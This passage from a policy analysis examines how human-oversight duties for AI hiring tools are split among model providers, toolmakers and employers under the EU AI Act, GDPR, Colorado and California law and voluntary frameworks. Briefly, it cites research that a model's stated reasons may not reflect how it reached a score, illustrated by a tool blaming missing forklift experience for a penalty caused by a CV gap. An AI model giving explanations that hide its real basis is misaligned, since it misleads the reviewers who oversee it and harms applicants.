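Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature assumed the extra work would take 0.4 of a full-time post in the first budget year, which suggests it expected few investigations.

Rejected applicants cannot sue under the new law but can still sue under the state's discrimination law. In those cases, developers and deployers share liability according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

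The law also voids contract terms that make one firm cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. B therefore cannot use its terms of service to make D pay for discrimination that B caused, provided D used the tool as intended.

### Rules that depend on whether a person decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data. If two organisations determine this together, both are controllers. For D's vacancies, the controller is D.

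The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators do not accept a token review, such as an employer having someone click "approve" to avoid Article 22. The reviewer needs the power to overturn the decision and enough knowledge to assess all the relevant data. If E has neither, D's rejections may count as solely automated even though E approved each one.

D remains responsible no matter who does the review. It could hire an agency to check the rankings, or ask B's support staff to do it, but D would still have to show that the review was genuine. An applicant therefore knows whom to hold to account. However, Article 22 does not oblige A and B to explain the scores unless they are controllers too, so D can be responsible for a meaningful review without having the information the reviewer needs.

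*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's rules on automated decisions with California's, which have a similar threshold and also take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when a tool makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

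If E meets all three conditions, California's rules do not apply to the tool. Otherwise, D must generally let applicants opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An exception covers tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. A CV-screening tool might qualify.

Article 22 and California's rules both give D an incentive to involve a person in the decision. This incentive is good if regulators check what the person does, but if they rarely check, D has a reason to hire someone who is a reviewer only on paper. Colorado's law avoids this problem because it covers any tool that ranks applicants, no matter how carefully E works.

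### Voluntary frameworks

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares the EU's rules with guidance from the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. Wang finds that most of these frameworks put more weight on the organisations that use AI than on model providers. Wang, who works for a company in Toronto, also argues that deployers should have the final say over what AI does in their business, using a control scheme Wang had proposed earlier. Because the finding supports that argument, Wang's labels for the frameworks deserve some caution, though it is easier to establish whom each framework addresses.

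The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It groups their work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For generative AI, NIST advises each organisation to adapt the framework to its needs, resources and tolerance for risk.

A, B and D could therefore all adopt NIST's framework, which covers more of the chain than Colorado's law does. But the framework does not ensure that anyone does a particular task. If each firm decides for itself what to do, each could assume that another is comparing men's and women's scores.

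Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI calls for meaningful human control of AI agents, and the organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for them. Japan's guidance for businesses that use AI recommends precautions throughout a system's life. Canada's code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI includes guidance for managers on oversight and monitoring.

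None of these frameworks can compel a firm to appoint an overseer, but a contract can require a firm to follow one. For example, D might refuse to buy a tool unless B follows NIST's framework.

| Regime | Actors it addresses | Human oversight | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers, including some component makers; deployers | Developer writes instructions; deployer offers human review after an adverse decision | Yes, from January 2027 unless delayed |
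| GDPR, Article 22 | Controllers | Controller must ensure that any human review it relies on is meaningful | Yes, already in force |
| California's rules | Businesses above certain thresholds | Business offers an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions, unless a person was genuinely involved | Yes, from January 2027 |
| NIST framework | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Each organisation manages its own risks | No |
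| Singapore's agentic framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Deployer keeps meaningful human control | No |
| Japan's guidance | Businesses that use AI | Business takes precautions throughout the system's life | No |
| Canada's code | Developers and managers of advanced generative AI | Manager oversees and monitors the system | No |

### Three legal forms of overseer

These regimes also differ in what they expect of the overseer. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), an abstract for a 2026 conference at the National University of Singapore, Goldenfein argues that researchers wrongly treat human oversight as one general thing. Goldenfein distinguishes three legal forms, in which the overseer is a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". In this account, each form creates a different relationship between the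 overseer and the organisation that controls the automation, and organisations use these arrangements to manage efficiency, control and liability.

The abstract does not sort particular laws into the three forms, so what follows is one way to do it.

Article 22 and California's rules best fit the final decision-maker. Under both, the question is whether a person really made the decision, and that person needs the power to change it. Colorado's reviewer has the same power but uses it later, on appeal. In each case the overseer deals with one applicant at a time and is not required to look for patterns across hundreds of applicants.

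The AI Act's overseer is closer to a system operator, someone who monitors the tool, watches for malfunctions and can stop it. Singapore's call for meaningful human control over AI agents seems to fit this role too. An operator can look for patterns across applicants but may have no say in any one applicant's case.

The supply chain input is harder to interpret. It may plausibly mean that one firm's product depends on a person whom another firm supplies. The AI Act allows this, because B can meet part of its design duty by specifying measures for D to carry out. If B specifies a weekly comparison of scores and D gives the job to E, E's work is one of the safeguards that make B's tool acceptable, although B neither employs E nor controls E's workload. In Colorado's weaker version, B writes instructions for a reviewer whom D must find and train.

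On this reading, E could hold all three positions at once. E decides on individual applicants for GDPR purposes, monitors the tool for AI Act purposes, and carries out a safeguard that B designed. Checking applications one by one for an afternoon might satisfy the GDPR, if E had enough time and information, and still leave the monitoring undone.

### Dividing actors by product or by activity

The AI Act and Colorado's law both have a category for organisations that use AI. They classify firms further up the chain mainly by what those firms make or sell, such as a model, system or component. NIST's framework groups actors by what they do, from design to use. Japan's guidance also follows the stages of a system's life, though it is written mainly for business users. The GDPR instead defines roles by who determines how and why to use personal data.

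Suppose B pays a contractor to label 1,000 old job applications as good or bad, and uses the labels to adjust its scoring method. The contractor's judgements affect every later ranking. Under the AI Act, the contractor probably has to sign a written agreement with B about information and assistance. Colorado's law gives the contractor a role only if its labels count as a component of the tool, which is doubtful. NIST's framework addresses the contractor more directly, because labelling is part of developing the system.

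Dividing actors by activity therefore leaves fewer of them out, but NIST's framework is voluntary, so the contractor can ignore it without breaking any rule. Among the binding laws, Colorado's definition of a developer covers some component makers that the AI Act's named roles omit, but it exempts those that do not know how their component is used. Article 22 of the GDPR imposes a duty on fewer actors than either law, yet it always leaves someone responsible for the decision.

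A legislature could combine the two approaches by making a list like NIST's binding. It would then have to specify the duties of designers, developers and users separately, which NIST leaves largely to the organisations themselves. It would also have to avoid repealing those duties before they took effect, as Colorado did with its duty of reasonable care.

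## The case for dividing oversight by role

Supporters of the present approach argue that each actor should be responsible for the part of oversight it controls. B, which builds the screening tool, decides what appears on the recruiter's screen, so it should be responsible for the design and the instructions. D, the employer, decides who checks the rankings and how much time that person gets, so it should be responsible for the staff and the setting. Supporters accept that the rules have gaps, but they would close them with clearer thresholds, contracts, standards and guidance instead of a general duty on everyone in the chain.

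*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a position paper from the software trade group BSA, sums up the principle as "responsibilities should fit the role of the company". BSA argues that under this approach firms can carry out their duties with the information they have, customers are safer because the firm best placed to spot a risk must deal with it, and the rules work in practice.

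The argument rests largely on who holds which knowledge, since developers know the model and employers know the setting. A firm between the two, like B, knows what it changed but sees neither the model's early training nor the tool's later use. BSA concludes that the deployer is generally best placed to build human oversight into its operations, review outputs and receive complaints.

That is partly right, since only D can give the recruiter, E, more than one afternoon to review 400 applications. But it leaves most of the oversight to the customers of the companies BSA represents. If the screen shows a score without reasons, extra time will not help E much, and only B can change the screen. The AI Act also requires more of B than BSA's summary suggests, because B must design the tool so that people can oversee it.

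Teichmann (2026) argues for a similar division based on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The benefit principle could lead to a different result from BSA's, because A, the model provider, earns money from every tool built on its model and so might have some duty even for uses it cannot see.

### Roots in product safety law

EU product safety law has long divided duties by role. Its New Legislative Framework underlies rules on goods from toys to machinery. The manufacturer of a bread slicer assesses the hazards, fits a guard, writes the instructions and applies the CE marking. Importers and distributors check that the manufacturer has done so, and the bakery that buys the slicer does not have to repeat the assessment. The AI Act puts the provider in the manufacturer's place. It also gives duties to deployers, whereas product law mostly leaves users' duties to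 other rules, such as workplace safety law.

The framework also covers products that someone changes after the sale. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, traces the AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" to this framework in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The paper is one of two by Schnurr that CERRE published together as *How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain*. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input, though the views are Schnurr's own.

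Under the European Commission's 2022 guide to product rules, a changed product counts as a new one if three conditions hold:

- its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee;
- the hazard is of a different kind, or the risk is higher;
- someone supplies the changed product or puts it into service.

A dealer that removes a bread slicer's guard to fit bigger loaves, then sells the slicer, would take on the manufacturer's duties. It would not have to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect.

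The comparison with machines is limited because a guard protects whoever uses the slicer, while a warning on E's screen protects an applicant only if E reads it and has time to act. Product law works best for safeguards that a manufacturer can build in, but human oversight also depends on staff whom the manufacturer never meets.

### Certainty, cost and duplicated checks

The Act's preamble gives legal certainty as the reason for specifying when another firm becomes the provider (*Recital 84*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). If B knows from the start that it has the design duties, it can budget for them before it writes any code. A regulator also knows which firm to ask about the screen.

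Dividing the work should also save money. Suppose B has 200 customers and a full bias test of the tool costs €20,000. If every customer had to repeat B's test, they would spend €4 million in total, and most would learn nothing new. The saving is real only where the customers' applicants resemble B's test data. An employer that recruits mainly night-shift workers, for example, might find a bias that B's test missed. BSA and Schnurr give no figures for the savings.

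The Act's rules for resellers are also designed to avoid repetition, and give distributors less to check than importers. Kiejnich-Kruk (2025) finds that deployers' duties are generally independent of the provider's. D therefore cannot excuse an untrained recruiter by pointing to a fault in B's design.

So far, firms have had little of the promised certainty. In *AI omnibus* (2026), published in February, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still calling for the Act to become "credible, predictable and workable across sectors". It also wanted the high-risk rules delayed, and the EU has since delayed them.

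### What the NTIA heard

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, collected public comments on AI accountability. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reports good arguments for holding developers accountable and for holding deployers accountable.

Developers make critical early decisions, have knowledge that others lack, and may be best able to manage certain risks. Deployers choose the setting, which affects what the system does to people. They may also adapt a system or use it in ways the developer did not intend. Nobody can identify every risk before release. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms, arguing that they make the most important decisions about how algorithms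 affect society. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that checks before deployment may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting.

Many commenters concluded that accountability should cover a system's whole life cycle, with each actor responsible according to its role. NTIA agreed that both developers and deployers should be accountable. It added that developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers should report changes and actual effects back to developers.

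This support comes from people who chose to comment, and NTIA does not give the number for and against. The comments also concerned accountability in general, not human oversight specifically. NTIA left the exact division of responsibility to be worked out elsewhere, and its statement that actors "share responsibility" is also consistent with giving every actor a duty.

### Clearer thresholds for modification

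A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so dividing oversight by role requires a clear test of what counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a case much like D's. A retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the vendor has assessed it for that use. The retailer's HR department then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification unless the vendor anticipated them in its assessment. The retailer would then have the same duties as B, including designing the system to allow oversight.

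Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

A lower cut-off changes no code, yet it could double the number of applications that a recruiter has to read in the same afternoon.

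Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count, similar to the EU's existing guidance on medical device software. The criteria would include new functions that raise the risk and significant changes in performance, bias or interpretability. Schnurr also says that changes to human oversight may alter a system's risk. If the AI Office adopts that point, an employer that stops having a recruiter review the rankings might become the tool's provider.

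The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The Commission already has an indicator for this, which is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Firms can apply this test easily, but it only settles who provides the *model*. B could change every ranking by rewriting the instructions that its tool sends to A's model, which would take almost no computing power.

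Schnurr would leave routine updates outside the rules, because firms might otherwise avoid improving their systems. But many small updates could together change a tool a great deal, so Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of whether they add up to a substantial modification. These checks would add to firms' costs.

Providers also influence the threshold, because a change they foresaw in the first assessment does not count. If B's assessment covers a wide range of future changes, D can make them without becoming the provider. But B then has to assess those changes before anyone knows how they will work at D.

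### Model contract terms

The AI Act already requires B and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help B needs. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) asks how this could work when B does not know all of its suppliers.

Suppose B rents A's model through a cloud host. If every supplier had to deal directly with B, B would need an agreement with A, which may not know that B exists. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which B has an agreement with the host, the host has one with A, and information passes along existing contracts. Under this rule, only suppliers with a direct contract about the high-risk system would owe B anything. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and had accepted it.

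These limits would stop the high-risk rules from spreading to the wider market for digital services, but they would also leave A with no direct duty to B under this rule. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not address agreements further up the chain, so the host's contract with A might contain nothing useful.

The AI Office could publish voluntary model terms to make good agreements more common. Schnurr proposes that suppliers publish general facts about their products, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Suppliers would also send some information without being asked, including reports of serious incidents in other systems that use the same model. Such a term would require A to warn its direct customers if it found that its model marks down applicants who took parental leave and this counted as a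 serious incident. That would close much of the gap in the Act, but only for firms that adopt the term.

Schnurr lists the information suppliers might share for six sets of requirements, including risk management, data governance and record-keeping, but leaves human oversight to later work. Model terms based on these lists would therefore not specify what A must tell B so that E can carry out oversight. It would be useful, for example, for A to tell B whether the reasons the model outputs for a score reflect how it reached that score.

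Schnurr also accepts that unequal power and information can prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most. In *AI and accountability* (2025), the law firm A&O Shearman calls firms like B the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to get from the model provider what their own customers demand of them.

### Standards and guidance

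B could learn from harmonised standards what a well-designed oversight function looks like. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

No such standard for human oversight exists yet. The European Parliament's research service reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 only one standard was ready, and the others were still in development. The finished standard, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies as EN 18286:2026, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI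 systems.

The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to secure more transparency. This matters for oversight because the Act leaves terms such as "appropriate and proportionate" open, and a standard would settle much of what they mean in practice. Even a good standard would help B more than D, because the presumption applies to AI systems and models, not to how an employer staffs its recruitment office.

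The Commission's planned guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification could also help. Schnurr wants them to specify which documents and what technical access a new provider can expect from the original one. They should also settle who must report a modification. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which may have too many customers to monitor each one.

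### When roles and uses change

Dividing oversight by role is weakest where a system's use or a firm's position changes. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank, described seven different arrangements and criticised the draft Act for assuming a linear chain in which one entity puts a system on the market and answers for it. The final Act added a chapter on general-purpose models, but it still assigns duties to named roles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) argues that in the UK, actors' obligations differ but overlap, which makes it hard to design a single framework.

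A firm can also hold several roles at once. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain* cites research showing that some companies provide several core services along the chain. A might train the model, host it and sell a hiring tool that competes with B's. Defenders can fairly reply that a role describes an activity, not a company. BSA gives the example of a cybersecurity firm that develops monitoring software and uses it on its own systems, which makes it both developer and deployer. Such a firm owes both sets of duties, but it loses an outside check. If D builds its own screening tool, it writes the instructions for itself, and no customer will complain if they are too vague.

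Gradual repurposing is harder to handle. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they start using the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates. It is unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system, and it may not have noticed the change. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many ordinary users into providers. With a high threshold, the assistant could influence who gets an interview while nobody has a duty to oversee it.

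Defenders of dividing oversight by role answer that roles can change. The Act itself turns a deployer into a provider when it changes a system's purpose in certain ways. The App Association's *Distributing Risk in the AI Value Chain* (2025), a report on an industry panel, describes accountability as something that can and should shift with each actor's knowledge and ability to reduce risks. This makes the approach more flexible but reduces the legal certainty that is one of its main attractions. If responsibility depends on what a firm knew, the firm cannot be sure in advance what it will have to answer for, and it may prefer not to ask how its customers use its product.

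In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital connects AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, yet the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it with. Its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system itself.

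Each vendor may have done everything its role requires. Under the principle of control, the hospital should answer for the combination because it connected the systems and so controls how they work together. But it could oversee them only if the first vendor announced the update and the second disclosed the range of estimates its system can handle. Schnurr leaves the division of responsibility in such cases to future guidance.

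## The case for placing more of the duty on developers

BSA argues that the firm best placed to spot a risk should deal with it. That principle can also support a heavier duty on developers. D, the employer, can give its recruiter more time and training, but it cannot repair the model or find out why it marks an applicant down. A, which trained the model, and B, which built the tool, are much better placed to do both. Critics of the current division of duties conclude that B should do more for the overseer and that A should have an oversight duty too.

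The case for placing more of the duty on developers rests as much on their control as on their knowledge. In a discussion of misuse, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers have far more leverage than deployers, because they decide when to release a new capability, who may use it and which safeguards to build in. Some faults are also easier to fix in the model than in every product that uses it. If 200 firms sell tools built on one developer's model, and the model marks down applicants who took parental leave, the developer can retrain it once. Otherwise each firm has to discover the bias and write its own correction.

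Placing more of the duty on developers need not reduce the duty on deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system.

### What B needs to know about the model

B needs facts about A's model to give the recruiter, E, each of the abilities that Article 14 requires.

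| What E must be able to do | What B needs to know or get from A |
|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits and notice anomalies | The tasks and groups of people for which the model performs badly |
| Interpret a score | Whether the reasons the model gives are the ones that produced the score |
| Decide when to disregard a score | How often the model is wrong, and on what kinds of CV |
| Stop the tool safely | Notice of updates, and a way to return to an earlier version |

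B can discover some of this by testing. It could write 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in a year of parental leave, run them through the tool and compare the scores. But B has to suspect the bias before it can test for it, while A may already know about it from another customer. The result also holds only for the model version B tested.

The reasons on E's screen are a harder problem, because Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect the reasoning behind its behaviour. Suppose a one-year gap in an applicant's CV lowered their score, but the tool gives a lack of forklift experience as the reason. E checks the CV, finds no forklift experience and approves the low ranking. The explanation has made the error harder to catch, and more time would not have helped E.

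Other firms may also have changed how the model behaves. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions a firm gives a model before any user's request. Each organisation in the chain can add its own, and deployers and users are often unaware of the others. Suppose a cloud host instructs A's model to keep its answers short. The model might then stop reporting that part of a CV was unreadable, and B's tool relies on that report to warn E. B would see fewer warnings and might conclude that applicants had started sending better files.

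### Disclosure duties and the code of practice

Model providers already have to give system providers documentation that enables a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues find this obligation underspecified. A model provider could write that its model performs well on a broad range of tasks and add a few general caveats, and the system provider would have few formal ways to demand more. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore doubt that system providers will learn enough to make AI agents easy to oversee. The lack of information is less serious for a tool that ranks CVs, because the system provider can test its scores one at a time.

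The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice does little to fill this gap. It is a voluntary guide to the Act's rules for model providers and was published in July 2025 after nine months of work with more than a thousand participants. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. Their providers must always assess four risks:

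- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

They must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A could therefore follow the whole chapter and still decide that bias against parents falls outside the definition.

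The chapter is fairly demanding about the risks it does cover. Providers have to test how a model behaves inside larger systems, work through possible scenarios and involve outside evaluators. Gardhouse and colleagues call this framework comparatively comprehensive for finding performance failures, but they find little guidance on human oversight. The code briefly mentions making a model's reasoning transparent and lets providers choose the safeguards they consider suitable. B would also learn little from what A publishes, because A only has to disclose its safety framework and risk assessments at a high level.

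Gardhouse and colleagues do not want to move the whole duty to developers. They are also concerned that the Act requires little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. Their findings support requiring A to tell B more, but D would still have much to do.

### Measure 8.1 and responsibility inside one firm

The code does say how to divide responsibility for risk, but only among people inside the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk:

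- risk oversight;
- risk ownership;
- risk support and monitoring;
- risk assurance.

In ordinary corporate risk management, a risk owner manages a risk from day to day. Support and monitoring staff help the owner and track progress, and assurance staff independently check that the safeguards work. Oversight means that directors or senior managers supervise all of this. "Risk oversight" in Measure 8.1 is therefore different from human oversight in the AI Act. A director at A who reads a quarterly risk report is exercising risk oversight, while E, who watches the tool in use, is exercising human oversight.

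A provider that follows the code must describe the allocation in its safety framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 to promote a healthy risk culture. The Commission's report includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

Measure 8.2 reflects the principle that people need information and resources to carry out a responsibility, which applies equally to E. But the measures cover only A's own organisation. A could appoint an owner for every systemic risk and still have nobody whose job is to warn B about a fault. A similar list for the whole chain could go further than Measure 8.1 by making A the owner of faults in the model and B the owner of faults in the tool, and by requiring each to name a person who passes warnings to the next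 firm.

### What each firm can see

Much of the argument for looking beyond single firms comes from *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023). The paper describes an "accountability horizon", the point along the chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away.

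In the hiring example, suppose B reaches A's model through a cloud host and sells its tool through the reseller C. D knows C and B, but may not know about the host or A. A knows the host and perhaps B, but not C or D, so if A finds a fault, it may not know which employers to warn.

Even when two firms deal directly, one usually knows the model and the other knows the setting. Assessing risk requires both, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm can do it reliably. This is a good reason to make A share what it knows, but it does little to justify making A solely responsible, since A has never seen D's warehouse.

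When firms bargain for the information they need, they rarely do so as equals. A customer's product may not work at all without its provider, which depends little on any one customer. If B is one of 5,000 customers, A would hardly notice B leaving, but B would have to rebuild and retest its tool. Major providers can therefore offer standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and A could write most of its agreement with B. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) likewise treat AI supply chains as economic as well as technical arrangements, and ask which arrangements help or block redress when something goes wrong.

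Providers also keep control after the sale. If the model behind B's tool runs on A's servers, A can alter it overnight, whereas the maker of a bread slicer cannot alter a machine that is already in the bakery. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers reserve the right to change or withdraw their services at will, while disclaiming legal responsibility for what happens when people use them. They compare this with the software vendors of the 1990s, who claimed strong property rights over their programs and denied accountability for what the programs did. Those vendors, however, had much less control over a program once a customer had the disk.

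Data protection law shows how contracts can obscure who is in control. AI providers often describe themselves in their contracts as "processors", firms that handle personal data only on a customer's instructions and so have fewer obligations. The EU's Court of Justice looks at who actually has influence, whatever the contract says. But a customer or regulator first has to challenge the description, and a small firm like B is unlikely to sue the company whose model it needs.

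The paper is conceptual, with no new data, and its criticism of the draft AI Act is partly out of date. Cobbe and colleagues objected that a firm that repurposed a system would take on training and testing duties it could never fulfil, while the original developer would have none. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the system's original provider to help the firm that repurposed it.

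### How engineers see their responsibility

Some of the reluctance to take responsibility comes from how engineers organise their work. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects across North America, Asia, Europe and Africa.

The participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they usually thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, when another company then turns the pipes into gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components said "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further down the chain, a technical lead at a company with defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users.

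Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of splitting software into parts that people can build without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also lets each engineer treat the effects of the whole system as outside their job. Commercial pressure adds to the problem. One participant had no working time set aside for responsible AI, and another expected to lose track of what customers were doing once there were 10,000 of them. Some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors.

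Developers could still influence how their software was used later. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Anyone determined enough could still build a recognition system, but it would take more work. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its software unethically.

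These interviews show what some engineers believed before ChatGPT came out. Widder and Nafus recruited participants partly through existing contacts and referrals, and all but one were men. They asked about harm in general, not human oversight. The study does not measure how often firms failed to pass on warnings.

The interviews suggest that a legal duty on developers could make a difference. When engineers say they have no time for responsible AI, that reflects a management decision, which a law could change. But a company could also meet a new duty by paying a contractor to complete more paperwork.

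### What the 2026 map adds

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how the chain fits together. The researchers started with 36 model providers and searched the web for reports of their deals and partnerships from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. After they removed rarely mentioned organisations, 4,520 remained. Of the 50 extracted relationships they checked by hand, 45 were correct in every respect, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they could not check.

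The best-connected 10 percent of companies held about 80 percent of the established ties between companies, and about 85 percent of those that concerned AI models. The search began with large model providers, so the map covers them best, which skews the figures. But Cen and colleagues counted relationships, not sales, and they think weighting companies by revenue would probably show even more concentration.

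This concentration strengthens the case for a duty on model providers, because a rule for a few firms would affect many products. The map shows 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI, counting only supply relationships. The concentration also fits Cobbe and colleagues' account of unequal bargaining power, although the map does not include contract terms.

The map also includes real examples of indirect supply. According to one entry, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A firm relying on public sources could easily miss some of its indirect suppliers, because about 80 percent of the relationships appeared in only one document in a given month, and private deals do not appear at all.

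However, the map shows who deals with whom, not what they tell each other. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that each boundary between organisations adds trade secrets, unequal information and gaps in documentation. This is plausible and matches what Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023, but neither work counts how often a system provider asked for information and did not get it. There is good evidence that a few firms hold a central position, but much weaker evidence on how much oversight suffers because those firms withhold information.

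### Proposals for model developers

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a user may not learn of a risk: the supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it, or it may arise only when different firms' technologies interact. A duty to disclose would address confidentiality, but a supplier cannot disclose a bias it has never noticed. The proposals for developers therefore go beyond disclosure.

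One proposal is to give model providers an oversight duty of their own. It could follow the pattern of Article 14 and require A to supply its model in a form that lets B meet B's duties. A might have to:

- tell B before it updates the model;
- keep the old version available while B tests the new one;
- give B access to the records of its tool's requests and the model's answers;
- warn all its direct customers when it finds a fault that affects them.

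Keeping the old version available would help E most directly. If the scores suddenly changed after an update, D could suspend the new version without abandoning the tool. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly think that effective governance of agents depends on technical resources that let downstream firms monitor and override what an agent does.

A legislature would have to decide which developers the duty covers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that recent laws in California and New York base their stricter obligations on characteristics of the developer rather than the type of model or system. These laws apply only to large developers. This approach would exempt a university that releases a small model, but it could also exempt a small company with a very capable one.

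Fuller technical disclosure is a more modest change. Many developers already publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model's performance and limitations. Widder and Nafus suggest that each firm could add what it learns to the card as the model moves down the chain, and that contracts could support this. If another of A's customers found the parental-leave bias, that customer would add it to the card, and B would see it.

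Longer documents will not necessarily help. A card might say that the model "may reflect social biases", which is true of nearly every model and gives E nothing to act on. If the card instead said that scores fall by an average of six points when a CV has a gap of more than nine months, B could display a warning next to the affected applicants.

Information also has to travel up the chain. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers could ask new customers who they are and what they plan to do, as banks do. A would then know that B screens job applicants and could send B the relevant test results. This would let A see only a step or two further down the chain, and Cobbe and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily overcome the horizon altogether. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a central body such as the AI Office could pool the information that firms already collect under the Act, which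 would help find faults that appear in several firms' products.

Access for testing would do the most to address risks that nobody has noticed yet. A legislature could require model providers to give their customers the kind of technical access that a system's original provider must generally give its successor. B would then get a stable version of the model, permission to run large tests and a list of any system prompts that A knew other firms had added. B could rerun its 500 pairs of CVs after every update and test the model together with its own scoring method, which A cannot do alone.

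B would need people who can design such tests, and a small toolmaker might have to pay an outside laboratory. A would want to protect its trade secrets. But letting B test the model would burden A less than requiring A to predict every fault, and it would give B evidence about the combination of model and tool that E will use.

### Foreseeability and restricted access

The main objection is that developers cannot foresee every setting in which someone will use their model. Gardhouse and colleagues accept this point, at least for agents, whose risks depend partly on the tools a firm later connects to them. For example, A could not have known that D's job description asks for a certificate that no longer exists.

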